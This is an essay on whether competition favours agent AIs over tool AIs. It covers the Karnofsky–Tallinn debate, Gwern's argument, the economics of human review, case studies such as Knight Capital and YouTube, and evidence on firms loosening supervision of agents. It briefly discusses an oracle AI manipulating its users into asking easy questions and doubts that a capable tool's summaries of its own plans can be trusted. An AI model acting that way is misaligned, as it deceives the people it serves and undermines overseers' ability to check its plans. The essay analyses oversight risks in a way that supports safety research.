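# Tool AI and Agent AI: Whether Competition Favours Systems That Act

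## What is the difference between a tool AI and an agent AI?

A tool AI computes and reports an answer and leaves every decision and action to a person. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. The standard example of a tool is Google Maps, which compares routes between two places and displays the best one; the driver may take it, ask for another or ignore it. A self-driving car is an agent because it makes much the same calculation and then drives the route itself.

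The difference matters to people who worry about very capable AI because a machine that only answers appears unable to do anything that nobody approved. If tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, society could have those benefits without building the most dangerous kind of machine. The essayist Gwern Branwen rejected that hope in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents are worth more to their users and also become more intelligent, so anyone who sticks to tools will lose to someone who uses agents. Judging his argument requires knowing exactly what a tool lacks, and writers give different answers.

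### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction while assessing the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation. Its members expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. They wanted to work out beforehand a goal that such a machine could safely pursue, and called the property of having such a goal "Friendliness". In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed his doubts by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who thought well of the institute. They then exchanged six weeks of emails, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Karnofsky asked why the machine must act at all, since a computer that can work out the results of different actions could simply report them.

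One of the emails contains a few lines of code for what Karnofsky called the Google Maps AGI. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule. It then uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of each action on a fixed list, scores those outcomes and reports the best action. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step was beyond the people and computers of the day. Tallinn replied that he feared this step most because the sketch hid every hard problem in it. He asked what such a machine would do with a really difficult question, and what would stop the computation itself from having harmful side effects.

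In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, and a reader of the forum LessWrong reposted the part on tools as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. (Gwern's page mistakenly gives the year as 2013.) The repost contains the best-known version of the distinction, written as two short sets of instructions. In them, P is some parameter, such as speed of arrival, and D is the data the program already has.

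- **Tool:** (1) work out from D which action A would make P as high as possible; (2) explain the result to the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to on the way, and which other actions also score well.
- **Agent:** (1) work out from D which action A would make P as high as possible; (2) do A.

The two programs share the same first step, which contains all the intelligence. If programmers can separate that step from the second, they can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky believed the steps could be separated in most or all modern software.

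### Why he thought tools safer, and likely

Karnofsky based his safety case on the tool's instructions, which tell it to find and describe the action that would produce a high value of P, but not to bring that value about. He concluded that the tool has no reason to deceive anyone. It may misread a question and rank a bad option first, but that is an ordinary error, and a person sees the plan before anything happens and can change the question, as a driver might ask for a route without motorways. Researchers could also use a tool to test a goal they meant to give an agent later, by reading what the machine would do to pursue it.

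The safety case for tool AI covers accidents but not misuse. In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky agreed that his hypothetical AGI that works like Google Maps would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its owner get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to seize power than about the AI escaping human control.

He also expected AGI to arrive as a tool unless someone could explain why it must not. As evidence, he pointed in 2012 to existing software that worked as a tool, including Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka. He wrote that even IBM's Watson, which had answered by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily list its candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, though he said he was not highly confident, that intelligence inherently means considering actions and scoring them before performing any.

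Karnofsky's evidence from existing software is now dated. In 2011 he could say that nearly all useful superhuman programs were closer to something people had written than to something that had taught itself. Developers now train the strongest systems, and a trained network need not contain a scoring step that people can isolate and print. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, contrasts a chess program that searches explicitly through a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once, its planning implicit in what it has learned. A person can still decline to play the network's move, so the choice between reporting and executing remains. But the network lacks the readable list of options, outcomes and scores on which much of Karnofsky's confidence rested.

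By 2012, Karnofsky had answered several objections. Some people expected AGI to come from a program rewriting its own code, and thought this process would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims, and suggested that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, yielding a better tool. Others said that scoring options well may require new data, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool treats D as fixed and, where more data would help, prints a recommendation to collect it. People could later stop reviewing some of these steps, one domain at a time, once the steps had worked as intended. This procedure is sensible, and it also hands over autonomy bit by bit because autonomy is useful. The usefulness of choosing one's own data is a large part of what Gwern argued four years later.

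The objection closest to Gwern's was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of rival teams. Karnofsky replied that a programmer reckless enough to do so would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security against such launches. This works as a criticism of the institute's research programme, but it does not deny that teams would race to build agents. Tallinn had already raised the point in 2011, when he asked whether groups with competing Google Maps AGIs would be under enormous pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky said yes, but thought it hardly relevant, because the first unscrupulous owner to switch one on would probably win outright.

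Tallinn and Karnofsky never agreed. In their last exchange of emails, Tallinn described Karnofsky as at least 99% confident that the first AGI would be like Google Maps, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make a different kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position but close enough, and that they disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would probably use such a machine.

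### Tools and oracles

Older writing on AI risk already described the oracle AI, a confined system, possibly with goals of its own, whose builders let it do nothing but answer questions. In 2011 Karnofsky still called his Google Maps AGI a form of oracle, but a year later he insisted that tools and oracles were different. He had read about two kinds of oracle. One was a hostile agent in a box, which people hoped to control by force. The other had a carefully designed goal of answering questions helpfully, and he thought that goal might be as hard to get right as Friendliness itself. A tool, on his account, has no motivation at all, so it is neither trapped nor friendly.

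The difference between a tool and an oracle is easiest to see over several questions. An oracle with a standing goal of answering well also benefits from answering future questions well, so it has a reason to influence the people who ask them. Gwern, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mentions that it might manipulate its users into asking easy ones. A tool's parameter P applies only to the question it was given. A commenter under Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) likewise described the oracle as having a persistent stake in something outside the current question, but was unsure that the distinction would hold up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, did not accept Karnofsky's tools as a separate category, and in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) he relabelled them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Armstrong doubted that anyone could trust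 a very capable tool's summaries of its own plans.

### How a system learns

Karnofsky's instruction sets leave open how a program came by its abilities. Gwern's argument depends on it.

In supervised learning, developers collect a fixed set of examples with the right answers attached and adjust the system until its answers match. Gwern's example is a dataset of chemical structures, each labelled by whether it proved to be a useful drug. The finished system classifies new structures, and doctors decide what to try on patients.

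Self-supervised learning also uses a fixed dataset, but nobody has to label it. The developers hide part of the data and train the system to predict it from the rest. Language models are first trained this way, to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. People wrote most of that text, and people have aims, so a model that continues it well also learns to write as someone with aims would.

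In reinforcement learning (RL), the system takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system towards actions that bring more reward. The usual goal is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system's behaviour determines which situations it meets and what it learns from, whereas in the other two methods the data would be the same whatever the system answered.

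Most chatbots are a mixture. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, then ask people to rate its answers and use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give answers that raters prefer.

### Three senses of agency

People call a system an agent for at least three reasons. It may act without approval, so that its outputs take effect before anyone has reviewed them. Its developers may have trained it on the consequences of its outputs, so that the results of earlier outputs shape what it does now. Or it may pursue a goal that carries over from one step to the next and governs the choice of each step. Four kinds of software show that a system can fit one of these descriptions without the others.

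| System | Acts without approval | Training on consequences | Lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No: the driver drives | Not by design | No |
| Chatbot | No: it only answers | Partly, through raters' scores | Weak, within a conversation |
| Coding agent | Yes, within its permissions | Usually, for example on whether code passes tests | Yes, for the length of the task |
| Trading algorithm | Yes: orders go out unreviewed | None, if people wrote its rules | None, if it only follows rules |

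A trading algorithm shows that acting without approval is dangerous regardless of how a system works internally. A program of a few hand-written rules can buy and sell thousands of times a day without a person approving the orders. It has learned nothing and has no goal beyond following its rules, but it can still lose its owner a great deal of money.

A coding agent and a chatbot may contain the same language model. They differ largely in the scaffold, the ordinary program code around a model that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and carries out its outputs. A chatbot that suggests a correction to a program is a tool. If a scaffold applies the correction, runs the tests and sends the results back to the model for another attempt, the whole system is an agent.

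In a footnote, Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a pure tool. He assumes that Google constantly tests variants of the product on its users to increase usage and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the directions, the roads change, and the users' phones send the new conditions back. The service as a whole then adjusts its outputs based on their effects, so he calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. He offers no evidence about Google's actual tests, so this is an argument about what the label should cover rather than a finding about the product. Still, it shows that a system can leave every decision to a person and also learn from the effects of its advice.

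Karnofsky's two instruction sets differ only in whether the program acts without approval, but his assurance that a tool will not trick anyone depends on the tool having no lasting goal. A system can have a lasting goal without taking unapproved actions. For example, an oracle may have the standing aim of answering well, yet never act except by answering. The inference from not acting to not tricking anyone looks sound for a program that just loops over a list and prints the best option, but it needs a separate argument for a system whose developers trained it on how people react to its reports.

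### Bengio's three components

Bengio and colleagues divide agency differently, into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the changes it can make in the world. They write that a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply learns the probabilities in its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its makers artificially give double weight to one class.

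By this standard, a language model trained only to predict the next word has no goal. Developers usually give it one afterwards through instruction training and reinforcement learning from human ratings. A scaffold can also give a goal to a model that hasn't had this further training, by including the goal in the text the model reads at every step. The model then produces what a person with that goal would have written.

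Affordances correspond roughly to acting without approval, but the term is broader. Bengio and colleagues count a confined system's influence on its human operators as an affordance, so a chatbot has some. Goal-directedness corresponds to the lasting goal, because holding to a preference requires a persistent state that keeps track of it. Training on consequences has no matching pillar. It is one way a system can acquire goals, and imitating people who have goals is another. Intelligence matches none of the three senses, since a tool can be as intelligent as its makers can make it.

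Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars (intelligence, goals and affordances) to pose the risk of humans losing control of it, and that removing any one would deal with most of that risk. Their proposal, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and narrows the affordances to reporting probabilities. This is a more careful version of Karnofsky's hope, and it depends on being able to raise a system's intelligence while limiting its goals and affordances.

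### Gwern's thesis

Gwern argues that tool-only AI is unstable, for both economic and epistemic reasons. Economically, agents do more for their users. People want the journey made or the profit earned, advice is only a substitute, and a person who must approve each step adds delay and error. Agents also become better at learning and answering questions, because the methods that let a system choose actions also let it choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, when to consult outside resources and even how to design itself. Gwern therefore expects users of agents to outcompete users of tools, because their systems will be better at acting, learning and answering questions. He allows that regulation, fear of disaster or unusual circumstances may slow or stop the adoption of agents in places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

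Gwern's definition of a tool is narrower than Karnofsky's. Gwern's tools learn only by supervised or unsupervised methods (the latter include what people now call self-supervised learning) and cannot directly affect the outside world, while his agents learn by reinforcement. Karnofsky's definition would include a program that had learned entirely by reinforcement, as long as it now only reported its results. The economic claim applies to both kinds of tool because it concerns the person who approves each action. Much of the epistemic claim concerns how a system learns, and someone who accepted it could still train a system by reinforcement and then deploy it to give advice.

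Gwern has kept revising the essay since 2016, and the page now mixes forecast and commentary. He cites research from as late as 2022 and says that OpenAI had trouble getting human ratings good enough for training its language models GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). He also says that GPT-3 could imitate agents strikingly well after training only to predict text. None of this was part of his 2016 forecast. He reads the GPT-3 result as a sign that tools acquire agency without anyone intending it, but it also counts against his argument, because GPT-3 became capable by training on a fixed dataset, a method he had assigned to tools.

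## Why would a buyer prefer an AI that acts to one that advises?

Gwern's economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that buyers want a result, and advice is only a step towards it. A share tip that is valid for a few microseconds is worthless to anyone who must read it first. Someone searching a photo collection wants a particular picture, and a classifier's low error score matters only as far as it helps them find it. The buyer of a tool has to supply the remaining work, which means paying wages and accepting delays and mistakes.

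Gwern argues that better AI shortens every part of the job except a person's approval of each action, so approval takes up a growing share of the total time. The AI also leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to find, while the reviewer keeps making mistakes at the same rate, or at a higher one after losing practice. Eventually, he argues, the work is both cheaper and more accurate without the reviewer. He thinks buyers may switch even sooner, to an agent that is worse in many respects, if it is much better on cost or speed. The claim about time follows from arithmetic, but whether reviewers come to do more harm than good is an empirical question, and the answer differs between kinds of work.

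### The reviewer as the slowest step

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a job takes 10 hours, 8 of them on work that a machine can take over and 2 on review. A machine that works ten times faster does its part in 0.8 hours, so the whole job takes 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave the 2 hours of review, so the job could be at most 5 times faster. If the buyer drops the review and uses the original machine, the job takes 0.8 hours, which is 12.5 times faster.

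| Machine's speed-up | Time with review | Review's share of that time | Time without review | Further gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 20% | 8 hours | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 hours | 71% | 0.8 hours | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 2.08 hours | 96% | 0.08 hours | 26 times |

The reviewer works at the same pace in every row, yet the reward for getting rid of the reviewer grows from a quarter to 26-fold. This is why Gwern expects the pressure to increase as AI improves. (His own illustration is slightly off. He writes that abolishing a step which takes 10% of the time can raise output by no more than 10%, whereas the formula gives 1/0.9, or about 11%.)

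The law describes how long one job takes from start to finish. A firm with a thousand jobs can hire many reviewers to work in parallel, so that review adds to the wage bill without limiting how much the firm produces. Each customer still waits the extra 2 hours. The wait matters a great deal in trading or in stopping a computer break-in, but hardly at all for a report that nobody will open until morning. Waiting can also do a firm more harm when a rival skips review.

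Review time can shrink too. If software that marks doubtful passages cut the review from 2 hours to half an hour, the job would take 1.3 hours. This would save three-quarters of the time that dropping review would save, and a person could still refuse the result. Other buyers might review one job in ten, or only jobs above a certain value. There are many intermediate settings between a tool and an agent, and by the formula a buyer gains by moving towards an agent, even without giving up review entirely.

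### What an unreviewed error costs

A buyer gains by dropping review only if the saving exceeds the extra losses. Let c be the cost of reviewing one task, including the cost of the delay, q the share of tasks in which review catches an error, and L the average loss when such an error gets through. The buyer then gains when c > q × L, or equivalently when L < c/q.

If review costs $200 a task and catches an error in 1% of tasks, a buyer saves money by dropping it only when the average error costs less than $20,000. Dropping review saves $200 a task but loses an average of $50 if each error costs $5,000, or $1,000 if each costs $100,000.

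The more accurate the AI, the larger the loss per error must be to justify paying for review. If review catches an error in only 0.1% of tasks, that loss has to exceed $200,000. The reviewer's own mistakes also raise the break-even point. A reviewer who corrects 1% of tasks but spoils another 0.5% prevents errors in a net 0.5% of tasks, which doubles the original break-even loss to $40,000. If the reviewer spoils as many tasks as they correct, and the errors cost about the same, review isn't worthwhile even if it's free.

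Buyers therefore tend to prefer agents for work in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, such as sorting customer complaints, tagging photographs and suggesting videos. The same is true of software changes if automatic tests run first and someone can restore the earlier version, but not if the change goes straight into a system that moves money. Reviewers stay valuable longest in work such as prescribing drugs, approving large bank transfers, filing court documents or firing weapons, where one error can do harm that outweighs the expense of years of review.

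An average loss per error can mislead the buyer, though. A clerk who misreads a form usually gets one case wrong, but a faulty program can repeat its mistake in every task until somebody stops it. The relevant loss is then all the damage it did before anyone noticed. The buyer also counts only its own losses. If customers or bystanders bear the rest, a firm may profit from dropping review long before doing so is good for everyone concerned.

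### YouTube's change of recommender

A bad video recommendation does very little harm because the viewer can ignore it, and no staff could approve a separate list for every viewer. Gwern's example of an agent replacing a tool is YouTube's move from a system that predicted the next video to one trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the newer system worked.

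The model represents a viewer by their history on the site and assigns a probability to each of several million videos. It selects some as candidates, and a separate model ranks these together with candidates from other systems. A video that the viewer does not click earns no reward. If the viewer clicks, the algorithm adds up the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours and raises the video's probability in proportion to the total, so a video that leads to hours of watching gets a larger increase than one that leads to little.

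The main difficulty was that the training data came from earlier recommenders, which had decided what viewers saw. Chen and colleagues showed the problem in a simulation where ten items were worth 1 to 10 points and the old system had mostly shown the worst ones. A learner trained on these data without correction settled on items in the middle, and by the paper's formula it would choose the best item less than 5% of the time. They corrected this by weighting each example by π/β, where π is the new system's probability of showing the item and β is the old system's. This gives more weight to items the old system rarely showed, and the corrected learner found the best item.

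They made a second correction because YouTube shows many videos at once. It multiplies each adjustment by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is roughly the number of videos to be chosen and π is the probability the algorithm gives the video. With K at 16, the value in the main live test, the multiplier is close to 16 when π is very low and about 0.6 when π is 20%. The algorithm thus stops promoting a video that will probably appear anyway, which leaves room for other good ones.

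Live tests on YouTube's users produced modest gains. Chen and colleagues first let the system sample some less favoured videos and learn from the results, which raised viewing time by 0.07%. The first correction did not change viewing time by a statistically significant amount, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The second correction raised viewing time by 0.85% and slightly reduced the number of videos watched. These figures can't be added together because each improved system became the baseline for the next test, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out.

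A gain of 0.85% is probably worth a lot of money to a company of YouTube's size. But in all these tests the engineers compared versions of REINFORCE with each other, not with the old next-video predictor. For the effect of the switch, Gwern relies on a 2019 talk by the paper's lead author, who called it the largest single launch improvement at YouTube in two years. She was describing her own product, and the passage he quotes contains no figure. In live tests on YouTube, a different reinforcement-learning method significantly increased engagement compared with recommendations that ignored long-term value, so the advantage of training on consequences is probably real.

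The case is weaker evidence about reviewers, because no employee approved individual recommendations before or after the change, and viewers chose what to click under both systems. YouTube changed what the recommender learned from but not its power to act. Also, the buyer was the company, which wanted viewing time. In the same talk, the lead author said the new system could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar content, and a viewer might not have asked for that.

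### High-frequency trading and Knight Capital

In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell faster than people can follow. As an illustration, Gwern supposes that a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a program's decisions, so perfecting everything else could at most double its speed. Real trading leaves far less time for a person to review each decision. When an order system at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, it made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, which was too fast for anyone to approve them one at a time.

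Knight lost more than $460 million from those trades. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a firm cannot keep many people in its trading loops and stay profitable, and the few it has may not understand a fault in time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives more detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

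The faulty system was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code for it on only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was full, and nobody had tested the function since. The new code reused the switch that turned the old function on. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out purchases and sales after those orders had been filled. The router only followed hand-written rules, and it did its damage because nobody had to approve its orders.

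Knight's staff were monitoring trading to some extent. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The main monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not show the limits traders were supposed to observe, and fell behind when trading was heavy. When staff realised something was wrong, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function there too and made the losses worse.

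That last mistake supports Gwern's claim that people struggle to step in when a fast system fails. The rest of the SEC's findings support him less. A second technician could have checked the installation before trading began, without slowing any trade. A program could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or halted trading at a preset limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, and an SEC rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to have controls of this kind. At $1,000 per installation, a second technician's check would have paid for itself if it prevented one such loss in 460,000 installations. Knight traded too fast for people to approve each order, but it could still have used these other checks.

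In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and some other traders got worse prices as a result. Knight's own $460 million loss does not include theirs.

### Chess teams of people and computers

Chess offers a longer record of how the human partner's role changes as machines improve. In freestyle tournaments, players may use any computer help, and people call a human-computer team a centaur. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer proposed moves and the person picked among them. From about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, until people did little except prepare openings.

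In chess, people still added something to a computer's play for a while after computers had caught up with them. In The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov recalls that he could only tie his matches against two programs in 2003. By 2005, computers were at least the equal of the best players, yet the blog post *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* recounts how two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament that year. Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines, which he thought beat both a strong computer alone and a stronger player with a worse method.

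It is harder to say when human help stopped improving a computer's chess. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4, a later chess program, to compare 850 performances in freestyle events with about as many by computers playing alone, all from around 2005 to 2008. Freestyle players chose Stockfish's preferred move most often, taking 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but they took slightly under half of the top places for smallest average error. These results are consistent with the human contribution becoming doubtful in that period, though agreeing with a later program is not the same as winning.

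The evidence from 2014 was still mixed. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) reviewed a 30-player freestyle tournament he had just played in. He thought the play had been excellent about 95% of the time and that lapses in the rest had mattered a good deal. The lapses he lists include players missing their games, which fits Gwern's account, but also players leaving a computer to play alone when they could have worked with it. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess) reports that the winner scored 20.5 points from 29 games, so the games were not yet almost all draws.

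That August, according to *The Best Chess of 2014*, the leading American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played two games against Stockfish with the help of an older and weaker program, and lost 1.5 to 0.5. The result suggests that a grandmaster could not make up for a worse program, but two games prove little. Because Nakamura played against Stockfish, we also cannot tell whether he would have helped or harmed it as a partner. None of these contests tested that by entering the same program both with a person and without one.

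Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult computers, has since become very hard to win. An article reposted on Slashdot reports that 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd World Correspondence Championship were draws and that human error decided some of the others. A person can still occasionally find a new move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes one, at move twelve, that was "human inspired and computer confirmed". Programs had overlooked it because it seems to lose a piece in a shallow search.

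In the forum post *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern estimates that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in the board game Go. The evidence is consistent with a decline but doesn't establish when it happened. But chess suits machines unusually well, because everything relevant is on the board and a program can learn what wins by playing itself millions of times. A doctor or lawyer, by contrast, may know something about a case that nobody told the computer.

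### Experiments with people, AI and both together

Gwern also says that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of aviation accidents, and that it is unclear whether pilots make flights safer overall. Accident records cannot settle this, because they leave out the flights on which a pilot prevented a crash. A proper test has to compare the machine alone, the person alone and the two together on the same task.

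Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 370 results from 106 experiments that did this. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, selected from 5,126. They put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive figure in the table means that people and AI together did better than whatever they are compared with.

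| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI alone, where AI was the better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone, where people were the better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

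People did better with AI's help, but on average the pair did worse than the stronger partner would have done alone. Measured against the stronger partner, pairs did better on creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as text, than on decision tasks, where they chose from a fixed set of options. That difference was statistically significant, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, and the gain in those tasks might be due to chance.

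The last two rows matter most to a buyer. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's advice, which is how a tool AI works. Keeping the person in charge made the results worse when the AI was better alone, but removing the person would have lost a gain when the person was the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

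Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The AI alone was 73% accurate in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people with AI 69%, so adding a person to the AI led to 4 more errors in every 100 reviews. If all errors cost the same, a buyer would do better without the person, even if they worked for free. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and people with AI 90%, so adding a person prevented a net 17 errors in every 100 pictures. If the person's help cost $1 a picture, it would pay whenever an error cost more than about $6.

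These experiments mostly predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They found much the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The three researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the data may be wrong.

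The design of these experiments may partly explain the results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the original 74 studies and found that a typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 studies included any such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was a gain of 0.30, though the data are also compatible with no gain. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, a reviewer with years of experience and regular feedback on their mistakes might well do better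 than these volunteers.

Most of the experiments also had the person and the AI both make the whole decision. In the newer data, pairs did better when they divided the work, although this too is only a correlation. A firm might let the AI handle routine cases alone and send people the cases they are known to handle better. Most of the work would then need no reviewer, and the firm would still have human judgment where it helps.

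Average accuracy also doesn't fully measure a reviewer's value, because it counts every error equally. A pharmacist who wrongly overrules a program on ten harmless prescriptions and rightly stops one fatal dose makes the pair less accurate than the program alone, but is still worth employing because they prevented a death.

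## Are businesses removing people from the loop?

If Gwern is right about the economics, firms should be buying agents, letting them run unsupervised and getting more done as a result. The evidence by late 2026 best supports the first prediction, as large firms are adopting agents quickly. Programmers also increasingly let agents act without approving each action, though an automatic check often replaces their approval. But the output of finished products has grown far less than the amount of code written, and people still step in during many long tasks. Most of this evidence concerns programming, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI.

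### Who is buying agents

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents (going beyond experiments and pilots) in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller firms the share stayed at 22%.

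Chatbots are still more common than agents. Some 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents. Agents also tend to be confined to a few departments, and no business function had them at scale in more than about 12% of organisations. Still, 32% of respondents said their organisation had already decided against buying some piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents.

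Programmers' use of coding agents has also grown quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects showing coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

McKinsey sells advice on AI projects, and its figures depend on what respondents, many of them executives, believed about their own firms. The survey also does not show how much freedom the agents have. Tinkoff and colleagues define an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. A firm would count as scaling agents whether its staff approve every step or none.

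### How much work people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring delegation. It sorts conversations into two groups. In "automation", the user hands over a task and then gives little further input, or only sends back corrections. In "augmentation", the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn from it.

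Firms use Anthropic's API to build Claude into their own software. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses through the API as automation, compared with about 50% of uses on its chat website. By January 2026, it found that collaborative use made up just over half of use on the chat website. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that this share had risen slightly and that automation had fallen sharply in the API data. People who had used Claude for at least six months were also less likely than newcomers to hand over a task outright. They may be a different kind of user, since early adopters often had technical jobs and people who disliked Claude had stopped using it.

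These categories don't match the distinction between tools and agents. A request to translate a document counts as automation, although the user gets a text back and decides what to do with it, as with any tool. A programmer who spends an hour discussing a plan and then lets an agent carry it out overnight could count as collaborating.

Anthropic's June report (2026) offers a more useful comparison, between Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and its chat and Cowork products. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kind of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The difference was still 0.26 points when the products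 used the same class of model, so the scaffold around a model affects how much people delegate to it.

In chat and Cowork, people were also more involved in more valuable work, even though Claude did more too. For tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, people sent 1.53 times as many messages as for tasks from the worst-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per reply.

### What happened to permission prompts

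Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user before each action by default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people supervised it, described users gradually loosening their supervision as they came to trust the agent. According to *The human in the loop illusion*, in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

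Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user.) Experienced users seem to have switched from approving steps in advance to watching for trouble. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The study concluded that people were giving agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

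People who kept the prompts rarely refused one. The newsletter gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands an agent proposes are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

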